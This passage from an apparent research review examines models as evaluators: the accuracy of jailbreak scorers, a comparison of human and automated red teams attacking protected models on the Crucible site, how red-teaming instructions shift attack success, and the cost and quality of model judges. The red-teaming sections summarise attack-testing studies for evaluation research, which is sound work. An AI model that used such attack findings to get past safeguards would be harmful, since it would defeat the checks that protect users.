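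The best of the eight was a GPT-4o judge with written criteria, whose kappa with the human labels was 0.81. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) also found that structured scoring helped. The most accurate of its six scorers, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores each one. It agreed with people on 92.3% of replies in one dataset and 95.2% in a second, though JADES's own developers created the first. Only 73 of the second dataset's 330 replies were real successes, so calling every attack a failure would have been 78% accurate. A scorer that gave a single overall verdict was 85.5% accurate on that dataset, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

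Evaluators can't assume that a scorer will mostly miss harm or mostly overstate it. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini disagreed with people on 14 of 200 replies, and in 13 of those it missed harm. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tested attacks on agents, every error that reviewers found was a failed attack that the judge had counted as a success. MLCommons tuned its scorer to miss less harm, accepting more false alarms. It advises against treating the resulting rates as precise, but considers the scorer stable enough to compare systems with a fixed reference.

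### People and programs on the same targets

Direct comparisons of human and automated attackers are rare. HarmBench tested 18 methods on 33 models, but its human entry was a fixed set of prompts written in advance, so the attackers could not respond to what a model said. Competitions let people adapt, but their results are hard to compare with a program's. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that entrants range from experts to beginners, so an average understates what skilled people can do, and that a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts. Skilled people have nevertheless outdone automated methods against some defended systems.

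*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of human and automated red teams on shared targets. It analysed 400 days of activity on Crucible, a website where people try to get protected language models to reveal a secret. The data covers 1,674 users, 30 challenges and 214,271 attempts. A user succeeded by submitting the secret, so classifier errors could not inflate the results.

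The researchers used simple rules, a trained classifier and two model judges to decide which sessions were automated. They then compared users who had automated at least part of their work on a challenge with those who had not.

| Approach to a challenge | Solved it |
|---|---|
| Manual only | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 76.9% |
| Automation and manual work | 63.1% |

Automation also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so its lead doesn't just come from users automating the easy ones. But on several challenges only one or two automated attempts succeeded, and the users who automated may have been more skilled or determined. The sorting rules probably widened the gap too, because they labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests automated and sessions of 10 or fewer manual, so a visitor who gave up after two tries counted as a manual failure.

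"Automation" in this study also differs from the language-model attackers described earlier, because a person chose to write or run a program and often worked on the challenge by hand as well. The study is therefore better evidence that software helps human attackers than that models can replace them.

People who solved a challenge by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for automated solutions. This partly reflects which problems people chose to automate, since few would write a program for something they could solve in five minutes. Manual solutions were typically 13 minutes faster on challenges that called for systematic searching, and automated ones were typically 12 minutes faster on challenges where the model was connected to another system, such as a database. These timings don't clearly support Mulla and colleagues' suggestion that automation suits systematic searching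 and people suit creative problems.

The study can't show which approach finds more kinds of faults, because every challenge had one fixed goal. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) covers a wider range of systems and describes tests that imitate real attacks on whole products, including the software around the model. But it draws on the red team's experience and case studies, not on a controlled comparison of people and programs.

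### Volume and human judgement

Automation's clearest advantage is persistence. Automated sessions on Crucible averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones, and one automated session succeeded only on its 614th attempt. Automation also suits regression testing, in which developers repeat old attacks after each update to check that earlier faults have not returned. The scorer has to stay the same too, because changing it could alter the success rate even if the target had not changed. This was one reason HarmBench used an open classifier.

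People are harder to replace when nobody has yet described the harm. An automated attacker needs a goal, and its scorer needs a criterion, so someone first has to recognise that a new kind of reply is a problem. Petri also relied on people to supply realistic situations to test.

Specialist knowledge matters most when judging replies. The scorer in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 33% of successful attacks in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. The people who labelled those replies were experienced red-teamers without specialist training in the subjects, so the biology labels may be unreliable. Wan and colleagues describe the same difficulty with cultural and local knowledge. A programmer can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. The data in Wan's and Mu's studies were in English, so neither study shows how well these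 scorers work in other languages.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human judgement, and warns that badly designed automation could limit how well red-teamers develop their skills. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much a team loses by using fewer people.

### The effect of instructions

A red team's findings also depend on what it is told to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 human exercises and 190 automated methods. Some instructions only asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and listed its subcategories.

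To measure the effect, the researchers took the instructions from five human red-teaming exercises and rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and personal autonomy) at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. One model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tested every attack on five target models. A Gemini judge scored the 20,812 usable replies.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
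|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

The evidence on examples and definitions is the weakest, because those features came with the original five sets of instructions and another difference between the sets could explain the results. The researchers did vary the area of harm and the level of detail themselves. Changing the area of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. The main patterns also held when a stronger model wrote the attacks. But the experiment tested only model attackers, and human red-teamers may respond differently to the instructions.

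The most detailed instructions produced the highest attack success rate for psychological harm, but for autonomy and physical harm the rate fell as the instructions became more specific. The drop was especially large for GLM-5.2, one of the target models. Attacks on it succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions were for physical harm in general, but 5.3% when they were for one severe form of it. A team given only the detailed instructions would have reported that the model was much safer than a team given the general ones.

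## What a judgement costs from a person and from a model

If evaluators switched because of price, a model's judgement must have become much cheaper than a person's at about the time they switched. Some researchers paid for both kinds of judgement on the same task, or estimated both costs, and found a large gap as early as 2023.

### Human and model costs on the same task

In 2023 Dubois and colleagues paid crowd workers \$300 per 1,000 comparisons. Their pool of model evaluators was 25 times cheaper, at \$12 per 1,000, and matched the majority of workers about as often as another worker did. The 50-fold saving they advertise refers to the \$6 version they used to simulate training data, in which they deliberately reversed some verdicts.

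Testing one chatbot on the researchers' 805 requests cost \$242 in crowd labour and would cost about \$10 at the models' rate. The difference matters most to developers who test often. Evaluating 50 versions of a chatbot would cost \$12,100 with crowd workers and about \$480 with models.

Labelling short texts was even cheaper. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) reported that a ChatGPT label for a tweet or news article cost less than \$0.003, about a thirtieth of the cost of a crowd worker's label.

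*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and models judge factual consistency, or whether a generated text, such as a summary, chatbot reply or paraphrase, agrees with its source. The researchers paid \$572, or about 48 cents per label, for 1,200 crowd labels on 400 items, including two small pilots. Running one prompt on 640 items cost about \$4.50 with GPT-4 and \$0.15 with Google's PaLM 2.

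The researchers estimate that models are 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than people, but the ratio depends on what one compares. One GPT-4 label cost 0.7 cents, about a seventieth of the price of one crowd worker's label. The study used three workers per item, who cost \$1.43 in total, about 200 times the price of one GPT-4 label. The researchers' preferred method combined GPT-4 and PaLM 2 with four prompts each and cost about 2.9 cents per item, which is only about 50 times cheaper than three workers.

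GPT-4 was also cheap here because it wrote almost nothing. The prompts asked for a 0 or a 1, with no explanation.

*Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (Aguda, Siddagangappa and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar calculation for financial documents. The task was to choose the relation between two names or figures in a sentence, for example whether a company was formed or acquired on a given date. Labelling 3,598 sentences cost \$24 to \$51 with GPT-4, depending on prompt length, and \$5 to \$9 with PaLM 2.

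Aguda and colleagues estimated the human cost in that study, \$389, by assuming that one worker would take 45 seconds per sentence at the US minimum wage of \$7.25 an hour. Those assumptions give \$326, and a platform fee of about 20% would explain most of the difference. Both figures are probably low, since Dubois and colleagues paid a median of \$21 an hour and crowdsourced projects usually need several workers per item.

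The table converts these figures to costs per judgement. The tasks differ, so it is safer to compare across a row than down a column.

| Study | One human judgement | One model judgement | Human cost divided by model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, pool of models | \$0.30 | \$0.012 | 25 |
| Nahum and colleagues, GPT-4 | \$0.48 | \$0.007 | 68 |
| Nahum and colleagues, PaLM 2 | \$0.48 | \$0.0002 | about 2,000 |
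| Aguda and colleagues, GPT-4 | \$0.11 (estimate) | \$0.007–0.014 | 8–16 |
| Aguda and colleagues, PaLM 2 | \$0.11 (estimate) | \$0.001–0.003 | 43–78 |

The human costs vary by a factor of about four and the model costs by a factor of about 60. Whether models are "100 times cheaper" therefore depends mostly on which model is used and how much text it processes and generates.

Running an open model with 7 billion parameters on a rented machine probably cost \$3 to \$6 for the same sentences. Aguda and colleagues report \$29 to \$55, slightly more than GPT-4, but this looks like a misplaced decimal point. The model took one to two seconds per sentence, or one to two hours in total, and Amazon rented out that type of machine for about \$3 an hour.

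### The human work that a price per label leaves out

Researchers often need to check crowd labels, and they rarely count the time this takes them. Nahum and colleagues read every answer by hand and rejected 1,163 of 2,363, or 49%. Some workers had pasted part of the text as their explanation, and others gave explanations that contradicted their labels. The rejected items went back to the pool, and it took about five rounds to get three acceptable labels for each one.

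If reviewing an answer took one minute, the checking alone would have taken 39 hours. At \$25 an hour, that would have cost nearly \$1,000, more than the researchers paid the workers. Even after the checking, the workers' labels agreed with one another little more than chance would predict.

Costs had not fallen by 2026. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people and models whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, to people in general or to one specific person. Crowd workers who said they had expertise in English cost \$40.98 per 100 comments. Hartmann had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers, mostly for carelessness or low accuracy, which raised the cost to \$93.33 per 100 usable labels.

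Counting only usable labels, local students were better value than the crowd workers, at \$68.75 per 100 comments. They were also more accurate (80.8% against 68.5%), although with only a few students this difference could be due to chance. If every paid label counts, including those Hartmann discarded, the crowd workers cost less (\$59.82 per 100 correct answers, against \$85.13 for the students). Which group is cheaper therefore depends on whether the researcher can identify the bad workers, and a researcher who can't may choose the crowd because of its misleadingly low cost.

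These figures don't give a reliable price trend, because judging pronouns takes longer than choosing between two short answers. Still, nothing in them suggests that human labels became cheaper between 2023 and 2026. Hartmann's participants needed one to two hours per 100 comments, and wages limit how cheap that time can get.

Experts cost far more. Unell and colleagues cite rates of up to \$500 an hour for oncologists, whose tasks can take several hours. At \$500 an hour, even a ten-minute judgement would cost \$83, about 280 times as much as one AlpacaFarm comparison.

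### One comparison at different prices

Suppose a judge reads 1,500 tokens of instructions, question and answers, then writes a 300-token explanation and verdict. The evaluator runs it in both orders to reduce position bias. GPT-4 launched in March 2023 at \$0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and \$0.06 per 1,000 written, and Aguda and colleagues found the same prices that July. The comparison would have cost

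$$2 \times \left(1.5 \times \$0.03 + 0.3 \times \$0.06\right) = \$0.126$$

This is less than half the 30 cents that Dubois and colleagues paid for a crowd vote, but more than ten times what their model evaluators cost. Their answers were at most 300 tokens long, and their prompts put several comparisons into one call. Their pool of evaluators also included models other than GPT-4, some of which were probably cheaper.

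The next table shows what the same comparison would have cost with other models. Davinci was the largest version of GPT-3.

| Judge | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Comparison in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci, early 2022 | \$60 | \$60 | \$0.216 |
| GPT-3 Davinci, from September 2022 | \$20 | \$20 | \$0.072 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | \$2 | \$2 | \$0.007 |
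| GPT-4, March 2023 | \$30 | \$60 | \$0.126 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | \$10 | \$30 | \$0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2026 | \$2 | \$10 | \$0.012 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 5,000 extra tokens of reasoning per call | \$2 | \$10 | \$0.112 |

Before GPT-4 appeared, OpenAI cut the price of Davinci by two-thirds in September 2022 and introduced GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 at a tenth of the price of its earlier GPT-3.5 models. By the end of 2022, a Davinci verdict would have cost about a quarter as much as a crowd vote, whatever its quality, so price alone was not what kept evaluators from using models as judges.

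In the spring of 2023, GPT-4 cost more than Davinci and over 17 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so people who chose it as a judge did so for reasons other than price.

Price could still have deterred an evaluator who wanted a judge as good as GPT-4, if that judge had cost as much as GPT-3 originally did. At \$60 per million tokens, the comparison would have cost about 22 cents, only slightly less than a crowd vote. A second explanation call or a few examples in the prompt would have used up the saving.

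### Why token prices and the cost of a verdict diverge

The comparison became about ten times cheaper in the three and a half years between GPT-4's launch and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which means its price roughly halved every year. Published estimates of AI prices usually show much faster declines. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50.

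The two figures measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the lowest price of a given level of performance, so a small new model that equals an old large one counts as a price drop. An evaluator who replaces an old judge with the best new one gets better performance each time but saves much less. At Epoch AI's median rate, a judge as good as GPT-4 would have cost about a quarter of a cent per comparison after one year. This is only a rough estimate, because Epoch AI did not measure judging and the estimate assumes that judging followed the same trend as the tests.

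In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that the cost of running a whole benchmark at a given level of performance fell more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. They also warned that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks came from using more expensive models. The price per token misses part of this expense, because a newer model may write far more tokens before it answers.

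In the last row of the table, the judge uses 5,000 tokens of reasoning per call, and the 2026 comparison costs 11.2 cents, almost as much as a GPT-4 comparison did at launch. Reasoning accounts for 10 cents of that. At about 14,400 tokens of reasoning per call, the comparison would cost as much as the 30-cent crowd vote.

Judgements can still be very cheap when the texts and answers are short. Hartmann cites a 2026 study by Morin and Marttinen Larsson, who used GPT-5 to label more than 140,000 passages for \$104, less than a tenth of a cent each. Each passage contained only about 15 words on either side of the word in question.

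Hartmann declined to publish a cost for the models in the pronoun study, although it was far lower than the human cost. Hartmann argues that AI companies sell their services at a loss, so a university that ran the models on its own machines would pay more. If this is right, the published prices understate the resources used. They are still the right figures for explaining why evaluators switched, since evaluators respond to the price they pay. A subsidy would matter more in the future, because prices could rise once evaluators depend on model judges.

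The environmental comparison is also unsettled. Morin and Marttinen Larsson argue that a model uses much less energy and water than a person doing the same work. Hartmann objects that the estimates they rely on measured a mid-sized, non-reasoning model writing a 500-word text, and counted a share of the person's entire environmental footprint. The objection seems fair for judges that reason at length, but it doesn't show that such judges use more energy than people.

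### Decisions that researchers made because of cost

Some researchers changed their methods to save money, which is the best evidence that price mattered. Dubois and colleagues put several comparisons into one GPT-4 call, which costs less because the model reads the instructions and examples only once. Suppose the instructions and examples take 1,000 tokens and each comparison takes 600. The model would read 8,000 tokens in five separate calls, but only 4,000 in one call with all five.

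A verdict costing about a cent can still be too expensive when researchers want to try many versions of a judge. Aguda and colleagues labelled only 3,598 of the 28,676 sentences in their dataset, citing the cost of the models. One run with GPT-4 cost at most \$51, but they tested six prompts at two levels of randomness and ran every combination twice. These 24 runs would have cost between \$576 and \$1,224 for GPT-4 alone, or roughly \$4,600 to \$9,800 on the full dataset.

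In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues found that adding three examples to the prompt made GPT-4 a more consistent judge but quadrupled the price per call. They kept the prompt without examples as their default, perhaps partly because of the price.

A fourfold increase would have raised the cost of the comparison above to 50 cents, more than the cost of a crowd vote. The prompt would also have grown to about 7,800 tokens, close to the 8,000-token limit of that version of GPT-4. The 2,400 calls needed to compare all six MT-Bench models on the opening questions would have cost about \$150 without examples and \$600 with them.

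An extra \$450 is a noticeable sum for a university group, but it would hardly have stopped a project that recruited 58 raters. Zheng and colleagues also left the examples out because they were not sure that a more consistent judge would be more accurate, and they worried that the examples might introduce new biases. Since the examples did not bring GPT-4 closer to the human raters, the cheaper prompt was probably the sensible choice regardless of budget.

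The results for financial labels were similar. GPT-4's accuracy was 63.4% with the shortest prompt and 65.4% with the longest, which included five worked examples with explanations and cost twice as much. PaLM 2 benefited more from examples, so the best use of a larger budget differed between models.

Zheng and colleagues also used single-answer grading for their later MT-Bench scores because it was simpler and easier to scale. Grading both turns of 80 conversations takes 160 calls for each new model, or about \$10 at GPT-4's launch price with the text lengths assumed above. Comparing the new model with five others, in both orders and on both turns, would take 1,600 calls and cost about \$100. GPT-4's scores agreed with people on clear wins about as often as its direct comparisons did, but the scores produced more ties.

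In these cases, cost affected how many items researchers judged and which prompts they used, but it did not make them return to human raters. Studies abandoned because a model judge was too expensive would be harder to find because they go unpublished, so the evidence probably understates how often price was an obstacle. Still, the evidence fits better with price limiting how much researchers use model judges than with price determining whether they use them.

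### When a cheap judge still needs expensive people

To check whether a model judge can be trusted, an evaluator also has to pay people. Even a small version of the alternative annotator test, with three raters and 50 items, takes 150 human labels. If oncologists spent ten minutes on each label at \$500 an hour, the work would take 25 hours and cost \$12,500. At the 2026 price without long reasoning, 150 model comparisons would cost less than \$2, so a cheaper model would barely change the total.

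The price of a judge matters more when an evaluator uses it to reduce the number of human labels. In the earlier example, the judge agrees with people on 85% of replies, and the judge and people each approve 60%. If people label 200 replies and the judge labels those and 1,000 more, the tuned correction gives the same precision as about 330 human labels. The judge therefore replaces about 130 human labels, which would cost \$39 at the crowd rate of 30 cents each.

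The judge grades each reply once, which takes 1,200 calls. With the same text lengths as before, these would have cost about \$76 at GPT-4's launch price and \$7 at the price of Claude Sonnet 5.5. This fall in price changes which option is cheaper, at least for an evaluator who corrects the judge's scores and can get good labels from a crowd. Hiring crowd workers for the extra 130 labels would have been cheaper in 2023, but using the judge is cheaper in 2026. If the labels had to come from oncologists at \$83 each, the same 130 would cost about \$10,800, and the judge would have been cheaper even in 2023.

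## Judge quality from one model generation to the next

If evaluators switched to model judges because models had become good enough, giving successive models the same task should show when they reached that point. In 2023, Kocmi and Federmann ran the clearest such test by having nine OpenAI models rank translation systems.

### Ranking translation systems

The translations came from WMT's 2022 competition and covered English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English, with about 2,000 sentences for each. Professionals had already marked the errors in all 54 sets of translations. Kocmi and Federmann's method, GEMBA, has a model score each sentence separately and then averages the scores for each system. For every pair of systems, Kocmi and Federmann checked whether the model ranked the two in the same order as the professionals did, which random guessing would do half the time.

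In the main prompt, the researchers gave the model the original sentence, a human reference translation and the translation being tested, and asked for a score from 0 to 100. They also tried a scale described in more detail, a rating of one to five stars, and a choice of five verbal grades. They ran all four prompts with and without the reference. GPT-2 and Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, gave no meaningful scores. The table shows how often the other seven models ordered a pair correctly, with averages calculated from the published results.

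| Model | Main prompt | Average of eight prompts | Worst and best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage | 39.1% | 48.4% | 35.0%, 58.4% |
| Curie | 54.4% | 48.2% | 37.2%, 61.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | 85.8% | 83.0% | 78.1%, 88.3% |
| ChatGPT | 81.0% | 83.6% | 81.0%, 87.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 88.0% | 84.4% | 78.8%, 88.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.5% | 83.3% | 62.0%, 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | 89.8% | 89.5% | 87.6%, 91.2% |

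Babbage and Curie did no better than guessing. The next model, text-davinci-002, was about 35 percentage points more accurate on average. The three models after it were hardly any better, and GPT-4 then improved accuracy by another five or six points.

The best earlier metric was MetricX XXL, a model trained on human ratings of translations, which ordered 85.0% of pairs correctly. The published percentages fit a total of 274 pairs, so text-davinci-002 beat it by only two pairs with the main prompt, and GPT-4 by 13. The lead was larger when the judge had no reference translation, which is useful because someone would otherwise have to write one. Without a reference, the best earlier metric ordered 78.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 83.9% for text-davinci-002 and 87.6% for GPT-4.

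GPT-4 was also much less sensitive to the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 62.0% when asked to choose a verbal grade without a reference, whereas GPT-4's worst prompt still beat MetricX XXL. An evaluator with no human ratings to help choose a prompt would have been much safer with GPT-4.

The models had probably not seen the test set. OpenAI said the models' training data ended in September 2021, and WMT created the test set in the second half of 2022.

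### Size and instruction tuning

The jump from Curie to text-davinci-002 is hard to attribute to one cause. OpenAI developed text-davinci-002 from the largest GPT-3 line, trained it on data up to June 2021 instead of October 2019, and used a newer version of instruction tuning.

Instruction tuning alone can't explain the jump, because OpenAI had also instruction-tuned the versions of Babbage and Curie in this test. Misunderstanding the format doesn't fully explain the small models' failure either. With the main prompt, Babbage gave an invalid reply for 750 of 106,758 translations, yet its ranking was no better than chance. Format was a serious problem with some other prompts. When the prompt described the scale in more detail, Babbage gave 89,599 invalid replies.

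A fairer test of the effect of model size would have included a small model with the same data and tuning as text-davinci-002. Adding the original Davinci, which had no tuning, could have tested the effect of tuning. Without those comparisons, several gradual improvements may look like one sudden jump because they appeared in the same model.

### Scores for single translations

GPT-4's lead over the older metrics disappeared when Kocmi and Federmann compared them on single translations. The next table shows the two kinds of result for the main prompt. Its last column gives Kendall's tau, averaged over the three language pairs.

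| Judge or metric | Pairs of systems in the right order | Tau on single translations |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 70.8% | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.5% | 0.25 |
| text-davinci-002 | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| text-davinci-003 | 88.0% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 | 89.8% | 0.37 |
| MetricX XXL | 85.0% | 0.40 |

Ties explain part of this. GPT-4 gave 53% of the translations a score of exactly 95, and 83% a score of 90, 95 or 100. Ties between translations that people ranked differently lower a judge's tau, but they do much less harm to an average over 2,000 sentences. With its best prompt for this purpose, GPT-4 also reached an average tau of 0.40. That was the best of eight attempts, so it is fair to say that GPT-4 roughly matched the older metrics on single translations but did not beat them.

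GPT-4 ranked systems better than the older metrics did, even though it was no better at judging the systems' sentences. This is probably because the older metrics made more errors that consistently favoured particular systems, and averaging does not remove such errors.

Starting with text-davinci-002, language models became competitive at judging which translation system was best. Even GPT-4 was not clearly more accurate than a trained metric at finding the bad sentences in a document, but it had the advantage of not needing training on translation ratings.

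### Eleven months before the first results

A forum thread, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, and Analytics India Magazine both date OpenAI's announcement of text-davinci-002 to 15 March 2022. The model, which could rank translation systems about as well as the best metric, had been available for almost eleven months when Kocmi and Federmann got their first good results with it in early February 2023.

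The researchers could not have run this exact test much earlier, because WMT only released the data in December 2022, but they could have used ratings from previous years. Few people may have thought to try. OpenAI presented text-davinci-002 as a new version of GPT-3 that could insert text into the middle of a document, and illustrated this with an outline and some computer code.

Price was probably a minor obstacle to this use. OpenAI charged the same for text-davinci-002 as for earlier Davinci models, and it cut that price by two-thirds in September 2022. If each prompt took 200 tokens, scoring one system's 2,000 sentences would have cost about \$24 before the cut and \$8 afterwards.

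Other groups may have used the model as a judge without publishing their results, so the field's delay could have been shorter. Still, the case suggests that evaluators did not adopt model judges as soon as the models could do the job.

### More stable verdicts from GPT-4

Translation had good automatic metrics before model judges existed, but chatbot answers did not. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 as judges on the same sample of about 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes. The last column counts the comparisons in which both the judge and the voter chose a winner.

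| Judge | Agreement on all votes | Agreement on clear wins | Clear wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 1,475 |

GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by ten points on all votes but by only four on clear wins. Much of its lead came from giving the same verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, because they counted a reversed verdict as a tie.

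Going by the table, GPT-4 picked the voter's favourite in about 55% of all comparisons and GPT-3.5 in about 42%. If GPT-3.5 had given as many clear verdicts as GPT-4 and still been right in 83% of them, it would have closed roughly four-fifths of that gap.

This estimate probably understates how much better GPT-4 was at judging. Its 87% includes the comparisons on which only GPT-4 gave a stable verdict, which were presumably harder. On the easier cases, where any two of the three models both chose a winner, they chose the same one at least 94% of the time.

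An evaluator can make up for a judge's unstable verdicts by running more comparisons. GPT-3.5 would have needed about a quarter more comparisons than GPT-4 to produce as many clear wins, and each one cost far less. But more comparisons would not have corrected GPT-3.5's strong preference for padded answers, and that bias was a good reason to pay for GPT-4.

### Different thresholds for summaries and dialogue

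The G-Eval study by Liu and colleagues also compared two generations, giving text-davinci-003 (a GPT-3.5 model) and GPT-4 the same three tests. The table shows the rank correlation between each model's scores and human ratings. It also includes the best earlier metric on all three tests, UniEval, a smaller trained model that scores a text by answering questions about it.

| Task | UniEval | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
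|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of news summaries | 0.474 | 0.401 | 0.514 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | 0.575 | 0.461 | 0.611 |
| Quality of chatbot replies | 0.417 | 0.585 | 0.588 |

On both summary tasks, text-davinci-003 was worse than the earlier metric and GPT-4 was better. On chatbot replies, text-davinci-003 was already well ahead of UniEval, and GPT-4 barely improved on it. If the standard is beating the best existing metric, models became good enough at different times, even for tasks as similar as these.

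The gain from GPT-4 was largest on the XSum summaries, which rephrase an article more freely. The Pearson correlation with human ratings of factual consistency rose from 0.211 to 0.558 on these summaries. A judge can't rely on matching words between such a summary and its article, so it has to compare their meanings.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the chatbot test was relatively easy for both models. This doesn't fit very well with correlations below 0.6, which leave a lot of room for improvement. GPT-4 was even slightly worse than its predecessor at rating how engaging a reply was (0.631 against 0.691). People's ratings of such qualities may instead be too inconsistent to reveal a better judge's advantage.

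GPT-4's scores correlated better with people's, but it may still have been biased. In a separate check, it gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than freelance writers' summaries, even across the cases where people had preferred the writers' versions. This is only weak evidence of bias, because people agreed very little with one another on these comparisons.

### JudgeBench and RewardBench

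All these tests use human ratings as the standard, which works poorly when the raters can't tell whether an answer is right. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test built from questions that a program can mark. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The judge then had to pick the right answer from a pair. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style gave few clues about which was right.

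The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. The judge sees each pair in both orders and writes its own answer before giving a verdict. It gets credit if it is right both times, or right once and undecided once. A verdict that reverses with the order counts as an error.

| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% |
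| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 70.6% |
| o1-preview | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |

Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing. A judge that guessed separately each time would pick the right answer in both orders on only 25% of pairs. It would reach 50% only if it guessed once and kept the same answer when the order changed.

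The large improvement came from models that reason at length before answering. For o3-mini, released in January 2025, more reasoning raised its judging score on coding from 83% to 100%, but on knowledge questions only from 63% to 68%. Working through code often lets a judge find a bug, but more reasoning doesn't help when the judge never learned the fact it needs.

Judges did about as well on this test as they did when answering the questions themselves. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of the questions correctly, close to its judging score, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 64.6%. The gap between judging and answering was larger within individual subjects. GPT-4o was better at judging maths than doing it (75% against 59%), but worse at judging coding than doing it (60% against 74%).

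A judge that is good enough for one generation of models also may not be good enough for the next, because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judging score fell from 64.3% to 44.8% when it wrote the pairs instead of GPT-4o. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on these pairs, although it had not written them.

A judge's score depends heavily on which pairs of answers the benchmark uses. Tan and colleagues report that the best models had reached 97% on the maths and coding questions in RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, while the best reward models got only 64% on JudgeBench. They suspect that some RewardBench questions had leaked into training data. In tests by Wang and colleagues using ordinary grading, GPT-4o scored 84% on RewardBench and 57% on JudgeBench, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 72% and 41%. The prompts and scoring rules differed, but those differences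 alone can't explain such large gaps.

Comparing scores across years is risky because the tests can change. GPT-5.4 scored 72% on RewardBench 2 in 2026, lower than GPT-4o's earlier score on the original RewardBench. The newer test requires the judge to find one good answer among four, so the lower score doesn't show that judges got worse.

### Small models as judges

If small models now judge as well as GPT-4 did in 2023, evaluators can get the same quality at a fraction of the original price. The evidence that they do is indirect, since none of these studies directly compares the original GPT-4 with a small model from 2026.

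By early 2025, small models were probably better judges than GPT-4 on questions with checkable answers. OpenAI's o3-mini, sold as a small, cheaper model, beat GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, by 14 points on JudgeBench, even with low reasoning effort. Its reasoning uses extra tokens, which offsets some of the savings.

Five small reward models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, scored 59% to 64% on JudgeBench, slightly above GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that a specialised weak model can judge a stronger one. But the comparison favours the reward models. They score each answer separately, so they can't lose points by changing their verdict when the order of the answers changes, and guessing would earn them 50% instead of 25%. On coding, four of the five scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

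Size has been a poor guide to how well small models judge. Qian, Sindhujan and colleagues (2024), in *What do Large Language Models Need for Machine Translation Evaluation?*, asked six open models to score translations in eight language pairs, using prompts based on GEMBA. OpenChat3.5, with 7 billion parameters, did best on most language pairs, ahead of Llama-2-13B, Qwen1.5-14B and the larger Mixtral. The Llama-2 models often failed to give a score.

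Specialised metrics trained on human ratings of a single language pair did much better than all six models. On translations from Estonian, one such metric reached a correlation of 0.81 with human scores, compared with about 0.70 for OpenChat3.5. But OpenChat3.5 roughly matched COMET, a specialised metric trained on many languages, on translations from Estonian, Nepali and Romanian, and did slightly better on those from Sinhala. All six models came out after GPT-4, but the failures of the Llama-2 models show that a later release did not guarantee a good judge.

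In Tiwari's 2026 tests, two small judges scored answers higher than people did, Llama-3-8B by an average of 23 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 10. Both models dated from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about newer small models. The most encouraging recent result comes from Lail and Markham, who found that Claude Haiku 4.5 outscored the larger GPT-5.4 when both graded each answer eight times. However, their benchmark doesn't cover every kind of judging.

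### How averaging can create a threshold

A sudden improvement in ranking systems does not necessarily mean that the judge itself improved suddenly. Suppose one translation system is slightly better than another, and a judge prefers the better system's version of a sentence with probability $p$. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the better system wins most of $n$ sentences is roughly

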